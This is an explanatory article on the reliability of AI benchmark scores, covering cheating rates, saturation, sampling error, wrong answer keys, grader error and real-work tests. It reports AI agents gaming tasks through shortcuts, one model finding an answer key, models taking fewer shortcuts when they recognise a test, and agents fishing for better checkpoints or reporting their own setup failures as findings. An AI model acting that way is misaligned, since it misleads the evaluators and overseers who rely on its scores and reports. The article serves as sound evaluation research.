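Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places in a new ranking of how often AI agents cheat. The ranking comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. It lists how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

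Faisal reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain, but its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is clear. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another set of tests, in which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. A reader therefore can't subtract Gray Swan's rate from a model's score on BrowseComp or HLE.

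A model may also cheat less when it recognizes a test. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, Fable 5.2's benchmark scores may include few passes gained by shortcuts, even though the model takes more shortcuts in ordinary work. Opus 4.6 did the opposite on BrowseComp, where recognizing the test led it to find the answer key.

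### Checking a published score

A score is easier to trust if the tester states who reviewed the transcripts and how shortcut passes were handled. Kouremetis and colleagues looked for such statements in the system cards or technical reports of seven developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI evaluate security skills, but none reports auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic does exclude cheated attempts from the coding scores in its card for Claude Opus 4.7. A reader therefore has to check whether the particular benchmark was audited, since an audit may cover only some of the benchmarks in a document.

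A developer's audit of its own scores is useful, as Anthropic's corrections show, but an outside review or published transcripts deserve more trust. The audit's method also matters. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their model judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their transcripts averaged about 111, so they added the program and the human reviewer.

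If the tester publishes a corrected score, the reader should check whether it comes from a rerun or from marking shortcut passes as failures. If the tester gives only the number of shortcut passes, the formula above still gives a range for the corrected score. With a pass rate of 60% and shortcuts in 5% of passes, that range is 57% to 60%.

If a score hasn't been audited, its likely error depends mostly on what the agent could access. An agent has little opportunity to take shortcuts when it runs HLE without tools, but it has many when it runs BrowseComp on the open web without a blocklist.

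## Saturation, sampling error and wrong answer keys

Even without leaks or shortcuts, a score can be a poor basis for choosing between two systems. A system that scores 94% on GPQA Diamond misses 12 of the 198 questions, and GPT-6 Astra, at 96.3%, misses about seven. Chance, a few wrong entries in the answer key or a lenient grader could account for that five-question difference.

### When a test stops separating the best systems

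A benchmark is **saturated** when it no longer separates the best systems from one another. There is no fixed score at which this happens. A test with 10,000 sound questions could separate a system at 97% from one at 98%, while a test with 50 questions can't reliably separate 60% from 70%. Models can still differ above human level, so reaching that level doesn't mean a benchmark is saturated.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition for saturation, that the best scores must be close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the leading models tie well below that, it calls the result stagnation, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 all scored between 56.3% and 56.8% on HLE without tools. That tie isn't saturation, because the scores were well below the maximum and all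 three models still scored about seven points higher than Claude Opus 4.8.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues took the five best scores on each benchmark and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance:

*R* = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the differences among all five scores are within sampling error, and close to 0 when the scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" at 0.7 or above, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 text-only benchmarks they studied, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

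The count of 29 depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself to keep very large tests from dominating the results. GPQA Diamond would count as having 14 questions and HLE as having 50. Suppose the best model on GPQA Diamond scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%. The index is 0.88 with the square root and 0.18 with all 198 questions. The second value falls in the "low" category, although a three-point gap on 198 questions could easily be due to chance. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

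They also looked for properties that slow saturation. When they analyzed all the properties together, age and size were the most consistent predictors. About 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the age trend alone could be chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

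Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference to saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to it, but they were also newer. Tests put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and one of them, ARC-AGI, still separates models.

The study found no effect from keeping test data private either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so it could have missed even a large effect. Models can still get better at the questions even when privacy keeps the answers from leaking.

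### How large a gap chance can produce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the similar questions its makers could have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For GPQA Diamond at 94%, this is √(0.94 × 0.06/198), or 1.7 points. For HLE at 65%, it is √(0.65 × 0.35/2,500), or about 1 point. When two systems take the test independently, the standard error of the gap between them is

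SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The scores of two equally good systems will differ by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference only 5% of the time. A gap therefore has to exceed about 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond, or 2.6 points on HLE, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In OpenAI's September table of HLE scores with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 (65.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (63.6%) are close enough that chance could explain the gap. GPT-6 Astra's score (57.2%) is lower than both by more than sampling error is likely to explain.

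The formula assumes one attempt per question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation, the choice of questions on the test and the different answers a model gives to the same question. Repeated attempts reduce only the second. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, five attempts at each question cut the standard error by about a third, and unlimited attempts would cut it by only 42%. Readers who care only about these exact questions can ignore the first source, but most want to know how a system would do on similar ones.

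Testers sometimes make the error bars too small by treating related results as independent. For example, five attempts at each of HLE's 2,500 questions shouldn't be counted as 12,500 independent results. Related questions cause the same problem. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Some grouping is likely in HLE too, since about 1,000 people wrote its questions and many presumably wrote more than one.

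*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. If that applied to GPQA Diamond, two systems would have to differ by 8 to 12 points before sampling error could be ruled out as the explanation, and no leading model could be shown to beat another.

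### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually find many of the same questions hard. If a test happens to contain an unusual number of hard questions, both scores fall, and the gap between them changes much less than either score. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. If only model A is right on a share *b* of the questions and only model B on a share *c*, then

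gap = *b* − *c*

paired SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

Suppose agent A answers 1,625 of HLE's 2,500 questions correctly and agent B answers 1,585, a lead of 1.6 points for A. If we treat the scores as independent, they would have to differ by 2.7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A paired comparison uses more of the information in the same answers, because it compares the agents question by question. If only A was right on 200 questions and only B on 160, the paired standard error is 0.76 points. A gap of 1.5 points is then enough, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

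Miller gives another form of the paired standard error, which shows how much it helps. If both models have the same standard error and their results have a correlation *r* across questions,

paired SE = SE × √(2(1 − *r*))

With *r* = 0.5, the paired standard error equals the standard error of one model alone. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this is about right for many benchmarks. A reader who sees only the two percentages can therefore estimate what a paired test would need:

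| Test and score | Questions | Standard error | Gap needed, independent | Gap needed, paired (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond at 94% | 198 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| HLE-Diamond at 66% | 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| HLE at 65% | 2,500 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| BrowseComp at 87% | 1,266 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Pairing works better when each model also attempts every question several times, because once both models have answered the same questions, most of the remaining noise usually comes from answers that change between attempts. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the scores of a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the test to separate them without either method, 8 with one of them and 2 to 4 with both. A small test can therefore separate models with similar scores if the tester runs it many times and publishes the result for each question.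 *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does the calculations.

A paired test can't correct for a difference in setup. If one model had a better search tool, the test could show that the gap in scores is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the model caused it.

### Errors in HLE's answer key

These calculations assume the answer key is correct. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the solutions to HLE's questions as unambiguous and easy to verify. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions and found many that did not fit that description.

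In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, to flag cases where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Reviewers at Alibaba then accepted 668 questions (27%) without changes. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to faulty questions, models suggested others, and a final group of experts chose a version that tested the same thing as the original. They repaired 1,143 questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) stayed uncertain, often because checking them needed rarer expertise or the question left out an assumption.

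In some of the 1,143 revised questions, only the worked solution changed, and graders never look at that, so 46% is not the share of answers that were wrong. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, and separately on those whose problem or answer had changed. The scores show roughly how many questions had a change that matters.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
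|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 10/38, or about 26%, of the text-only set. This calculation gives the same figure for most of the other models.

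The revision raised every score by 8 to 12 points but didn't change the order of the models, apart from breaking a tie. The wrong keys had therefore distorted estimates of how much of HLE a model can solve more than they had distorted the ranking. The revision also changed the gaps between models, reducing Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The gains may be somewhat overstated because models helped with the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the new answers may still be biased toward those that models tend to give.

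### The highest score a perfect solver could get

If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a system that solves every question correctly will disagree with the key on those questions and lose the points. The **score ceiling** is therefore about 1 − *e*. For an ordinary system that answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly and matches the wrong keys at a rate *m*,

score = *a* × (1 − *e*) + *m* × *e*

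If 20% of the answer keys are wrong (*e* = 20%) and the system never matches a wrong key, a reported score of 65% means that it solved 81% of the sound questions (0.65/0.8). Wrong keys also shrink the gaps between systems, so a true lead of five points appears as four.

HLE's ceiling is uncertain because some of the changed questions already had usable keys. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.0% on the changed questions before the revision and 50.2% after. If it never matched a wrong key, about 40% of the questions it could solve were usable in their original version. The same calculation gives 17% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On these estimates, 60% to 83% of the changed questions would have been unusable, which is 16% to 22% of the test, and the ceiling would be 78% to 84%. If a quarter of the uncertain questions are also unusable, the ceiling drops another 7 points, to between 71% and 77%.

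Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. It almost certainly misses some sound questions, so either the ceiling is in the upper part of this range or the model sometimes matches wrong answer keys.

If five answers in GPQA Diamond's key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97.5%, only 1.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%.

### Matching a wrong key

Like the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, wrong answer keys can help detect contamination if the tester can estimate how often a solver that hasn't seen the key would match its wrong answers by chance.

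Suppose experts have shown that the answer keys to 100 exact-answer questions are wrong, and suppose a model that hasn't seen the keys would make the question writer's mistake 2% of the time. That model should match about two of the keys. Its chance of matching ten or more is below 1 in 10,000, so a model that matches that many has very probably seen them. Multiple-choice questions need a higher threshold because guesses are more likely to match the wrong key. A model that gets half the questions right and otherwise picks evenly among the four other options will match the wrong key 12.5% of the time without having seen it.

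The weak point is the 2% figure. A question writer and a model may share a common misconception, and their matching wrong answers would look like contamination. HLE's filter makes this less likely, because a mistake that the screening models often made would rarely have ended up in the answer key. But a newer model might still make the same mistake as the question's writer.

The models in the study by Zhai and colleagues matched the original keys on 8% to 20% of the changed questions, but this isn't a clean test because some of those keys were usable. More suggestively, Gemini 3 Pro was 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on the changed questions under the original version and 3.6 points behind under the revised one. This is weak evidence that Gemini had seen more of the original answers, because the same reversal could occur if the repaired answers happened to suit GPT-5.2.

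### Graders that make mistakes

A correct key doesn't help if the grader misapplies it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that AI graders both reject right answers and accept wrong ones, yet most evaluations either treat their marks as the truth or make rough corrections. If a grader accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, a system with true accuracy *p* gets

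measured score = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

A grader with *t* = 98% and *f* = 2% inflates very low scores but hardly changes those in the middle. A true 5% becomes 6.8%, about a third higher, while a true 65% becomes 64.4%. A perfect system gets 98%, or less if some answer keys are wrong. HLE's original grader can't have accepted many wrong answers, because GPT-4o scored only 2.7% at launch.

This correction works for comparisons only if the grader makes the same errors with every model. A grader that knows the subject less well than the model may reject correct but unusual answers, which the best models probably give more often. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised a set of difficult mathematics problems by hand and found that two AI graders still disagreed about the answers. As their title suggests, scores can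 stop rising because the grader has reached its limit, even if the models are still improving.

Disagreement between graders over individual answers doesn't always affect models' overall scores. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models try to prove false statements, compared GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast as graders. Grok 4 Fast put 88% of the responses in the right detailed category, fewer than GPT-5 mini did, but the two graders gave the tested models almost identical scores. HLE's short answers are easier to grade than proofs, so wrong answer keys are probably a larger problem for HLE than grading errors.

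### Questions chosen because models failed them

The filter that kept HLE's first scores low also increased the share of questions with errors.

A question with a wrong key almost always passes such a filter, however easy it is, because a model that answers correctly counts as having failed. A sound question passes only if it is hard. If a share *w* of the submissions have wrong keys and a share *q* of all submissions pass, then

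share of wrong keys after the filter ≈ *w*/*q*

HLE's filter let through about 13,000 of 70,000 submissions, so *q* was roughly 19%. A 3% error rate among the submissions would have become 16% among the questions that passed, and a 5% rate would have become 27%. HLE could therefore have ended up with a large share of wrong keys even if contributors were quite careful.

Reviewers had a chance to remove the errors afterwards, but AI World reports that they were told to spend no more than five minutes checking each worked solution. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were wrong. It blames both the filter and this time limit.

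Zhai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After the revision, Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the changed questions correctly, but only about 24% of the others. Many of the changed questions were apparently not very hard and had passed the filter because their original answer keys were wrong. The same pattern would appear if the revisers had favored the models' answers, so we can't tell from these data how much each effect contributed.

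Scores on a filtered test can also rise quickly. A question that a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly may enter the test because the model failed it once. The same model would then do better on a second attempt without having improved. Other questions pass the filter because the screening models share a weakness that a newer model doesn't have. This may partly explain why DeepSeek R1, which the organizers hadn't used for screening, had the highest score at launch. The sound questions that remain tend to be just beyond what the older models could do, so a moderately better model can answer many of them. A rise from 5% to 25% on such a test may take less progress than the same rise on unfiltered questions of mixed difficulty.

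### The replacements of autumn 2026

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index, calling it an exceptional test "that has now been saturated". The same update doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% and corrected errors in the answer key of a test of reasoning over long documents.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined public set of questions from HLE's makers, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

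HLE-Diamond has only 1,000 questions, so its scores are less precise than HLE's. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by four points, just short of the 4.2 needed to distinguish the lead from chance if the results were independent. But both models answered the same questions, which lowers the estimated threshold to 2.9 points, so the lead is probably more than chance. The whole lead comes from the knowledge half, where Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the overall ranking doesn't help a reader choose between them for reasoning tasks.

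Artificial Analysis also shortened CritPt, a test of research-level physics. It dropped the 30 of 70 questions that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the other 40. If Astra would also solve the 30 dropped questions, its score on the full set would be 84%. Dropping questions that everyone solves loses no information about the leaders, but it lowers scores. Like HLE's filter, it also increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys, if there are any. For example, two wrong keys would affect 3% of the original 70 questions but 5% of the remaining 40.

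The new tests also changed the gaps between models. The best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader under the previous version of the index and is 12 points behind under the new one. That model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer hadn't yet released the weights. Kimi trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, which makes up 10% of the index, and by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which makes up 15%. These two tests, both new to the index, account for 6.9 of the 12 points (0.10 × 31 + 0.15 × 25). Someone comparing the two gaps could mistake the change in tests for a sudden decline in how open-weights models compare with the leader. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who maintains a gallery of language models, records the date of every score he copies from the index.

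### Linking old tests to new ones

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so any longer record of progress has to combine several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the tests through models that took more than one. They assume that every model *m* has a single capability *C*, and that every benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, so that

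expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 40% on its replacement, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. The replacement must be 26 points harder on the capability scale. Model B takes only the replacement and scores 60%, which makes it 8 points more capable than A. The formula predicts that B would have scored about 95% on the old test, so the trend line can continue even though nobody ran B on the old test.

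The same formula shows why a test becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. An improvement in capability raises the score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), while the sampling error is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). At 96%, the gain in score shrinks more than the sampling error does, so the test needs 6.5 times as many questions to separate two models as it would at 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* accordingly requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in its index.

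Artificial Analysis introduced a linked index, the Progress Index, together with the October changes. Its *AI Trends* page now uses this index for charts over time, which is sensible because a trend needs a scale that stays the same. The ordinary index still ranks the current models, since a ranking needs tests that are hard today.

Linking makes scores comparable across tests, but it assumes that one number describes a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Even with linking, replacing one of these tests with the other would favor some developers' models. Difficulty estimates for new tests are also unreliable. While almost every model scores near zero, the fit can't be used to distinguish a very hard test from an extremely hard one, and Ho and colleagues think that it overestimates the difficulty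 of the newest tests.

Errors in the underlying scores carry over as well. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report selectively or tune their models to particular tests, and that a model's value can change when new data arrive, even if its own scores stay the same. The formula also lets a very capable model approach 100%, so if wrong answer keys limit scores on a test to 80%, it counts the last 20 points as difficulty that models have yet to overcome.

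Even a well-linked index doesn't show how fast capability is growing in absolute terms. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a step from 130 to 140 need not matter as much to a user as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no known scale has equal steps in this sense. Progress has been roughly linear on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, but they also found that the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially with capability, so the same progress looks exponential when measured in hours of work.

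The models rank in the same order on both scales, but how much progress sped up depends on the scale. Epoch AI reports that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both measures support the claim that progress accelerated that year.

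## What a score supports about ability outside the test

A linked index can show that models are getting better at benchmarks, but buyers and regulators mostly care about tasks that aren't in any benchmark. They use scores to support three claims about what a product does as sold, what a model does in a plain scaffold that its rivals also use, and what the model could do in the best scaffold anyone builds.

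### The evidence each claim needs

To find out what a product does, a tester has to run it as customers get it, with the default effort level, the usual limits and all the safeguards. To compare models, the tester has to give them all the same scaffold and tools, and should preferably repeat the comparison in several scaffolds.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it launched GPT-6 Astra, using computer-use tasks it had picked to provoke misbehavior. Every model ran in a generic scaffold based on the computer-use tools that OpenAI and Anthropic both offer. The scaffold left out the automatic review and confirmation rules that users of Codex and ChatGPT Work normally get. Astra caused fewer bad outcomes than the other models, which is good evidence about how the models compare in that scaffold. Customers should see a lower rate of bad outcomes from Astra than the test found, because OpenAI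 reports that it does better with the default protections.

To find out what a model could do in the best scaffold, testers have to try many scaffolds, with large budgets and no safeguards. They can never be sure they have found the best one.

### Low scores and dangerous abilities

A model's potential on a test is its highest score across all possible scaffolds, so for any scaffold that a tester actually uses,

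potential ≥ score in that scaffold

A single score is only a lower bound on what the model could do, and only if the score isn't inflated. Leaked answers, tasks passed through shortcuts, or a lucky run can push a score above the model's real ability.

A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. This difference matters most when a developer or government uses a score to judge whether a model is dangerous. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in one scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. If CORE-Bench had been a hacking test, with extra safeguards required above 50%, a regulator relying on the 42% score would have wrongly decided that the model didn't need them.

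A developer also has less reason to spend weeks tuning a scaffold when a high score would bring restrictions instead of sales. Regulators therefore need to know how hard the testers tried to get a high score. If the score was still rising when they raised the token limit, or if many attempts ended in timeouts or unreadable output, the model could probably do better. If several independent teams tried different scaffolds and got similar scores, those scores are probably close to the best the model can do. METR found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds, which is reassuring.

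The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and will usually know when an attempt has worked. A customer may need every attempt to succeed, and a model that completes a daily task 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting through 20 days without a failure (0.9²⁰). A model can therefore be too unreliable to sell for a job but still capable enough to misuse.

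Open-weight models make the problem harder, because anyone can build a new scaffold for them after release. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that hadn't yet reached users. An earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity tests. A better scaffold could narrow that gap without any change to the model.

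The lower bound applies only to the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network 60% of the time may do worse against a real one with people defending it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried to measure ability outside benchmarks by giving models work from its staff's jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

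In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded models' work against the standards it applies to its employees. A score is the share of those standards that a model's work met, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

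*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

| Round | Model | Epoch's index | Average on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
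| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

In October, GPT-6 Astra led by three points on the index and tied on the work tasks. In November, the newer models tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the work tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index without improving on Epoch's work tasks.

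One reason may be that models with similar totals can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke down the index when GPT-6 Astra came out. Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Fable led by 167 to 164. Fable would therefore rank first for a job that needs more programming than mathematics.

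Chance is another possible reason, because 11 tasks with one attempt each is a very small test. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be barely too large to attribute to chance. The tasks and standards also come from one small research organization.

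The failures are more informative than the average scores. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in October, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In November's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not help much. They did better on well-defined tasks, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee.

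HLE can't detect most of these faults. Its questions come ready-made, and a model never has to decide whether its own experiment worked.

An average of 65% also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, as Hong and colleagues point out, since the requirements it misses may be the hardest ones. Even if all the requirements were equally hard, a model could meet most of them and still rarely do the whole job. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the work is acceptable only if it meets them all, and a model meets each one independently with probability *q*. The chance that the work is acceptable is then *q*¹⁰, which is about 1% at *q* = 65%, 14% at 82% and 90% at 99%. A model could therefore improve a great deal before anyone could leave it to do the task alone, and then become useful quite suddenly.

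Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test hard, but it also means the average score can stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

In another of Epoch's tests, agents must do a complete piece of research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would match the gains from a recent paper neither model had seen. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading, and 15% when adjusted for how much it slowed training.

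Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have had to check everything the agents reported. The test covers only one paper, and newer models have replaced both agents. GPT-6 Astra later did better, but it had probably memorized the paper.

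### Easy questions and reliability

A model can do well on expert-level questions and still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested this with a benchmark of 544 easy prompts, some with images, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models worked without tools, so the results describe their performance with almost no scaffold.

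The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and each could answer at least one prompt in every family of four. But they consistently answered all four prompts correctly, across repeated attempts, in an average of 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

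Some of that drop is arithmetic. If a model has to give 16 correct answers (four attempts at each of four prompts) and its errors are independent, a 97% success rate falls to 61% (0.97¹⁶). The top models did far better than that, so their errors probably fall repeatedly on the same prompts. About 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. A user can partly guard against such errors, for example by checking anything the model reads from a picture. An agent that can enlarge an image might make fewer of them.

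Kelly and colleagues wrote the prompts to be embarrassing to get wrong, and kept a starting prompt only if five models, given four attempts each, made at least one mistake between them. The prompts therefore aren't a random sample of easy questions, and error rates on everyday easy questions are probably lower. The selection is milder than HLE's, though, because a single wrong answer in 20 was enough.

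Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied the same problem in agents. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Their 12 measures cover four questions:

- **Consistency:** does the agent get the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task?
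- **Robustness:** does it still succeed if a tool fails, a date format changes or the user words the request differently?
- **Predictability:** does its stated confidence match how often it is right?
- **Safety:** does it break rules, and how much harm does that do?

The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because a good average could hide a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a company's live database.

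To measure how consistent an agent's results are, they use its success rate *p* on each task and average the following value over all tasks:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Pass^k also depends on consistency, but it increases with accuracy too.

Under this definition, an agent that improves from a 10% to a 50% success rate on a task becomes much more useful, but its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Consistency recovers only as the success rate approaches 100%. Slow progress in consistency may therefore partly reflect agents moving from certain failure to occasional success. This explanation doesn't apply to robustness, which is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

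Testers could report some of this for existing benchmarks with little extra work. HLE already collects a confidence rating with every answer, so testers can check whether a model gives lower ratings to the answers it is more likely to get wrong. A model that scores 60% and gives reliable ratings may be more useful than one that scores 65% and is equally confident in every answer.

### Do exam scores predict useful work?

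Failures like these support the common objection that exam questions measure something unlike useful work. Epoch AI's essay *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) traces the problem to how people build benchmarks. Testers want to run them quickly and automatically, so they choose clean tasks with a clear end. Real work is messier, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on it. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for particular tests.

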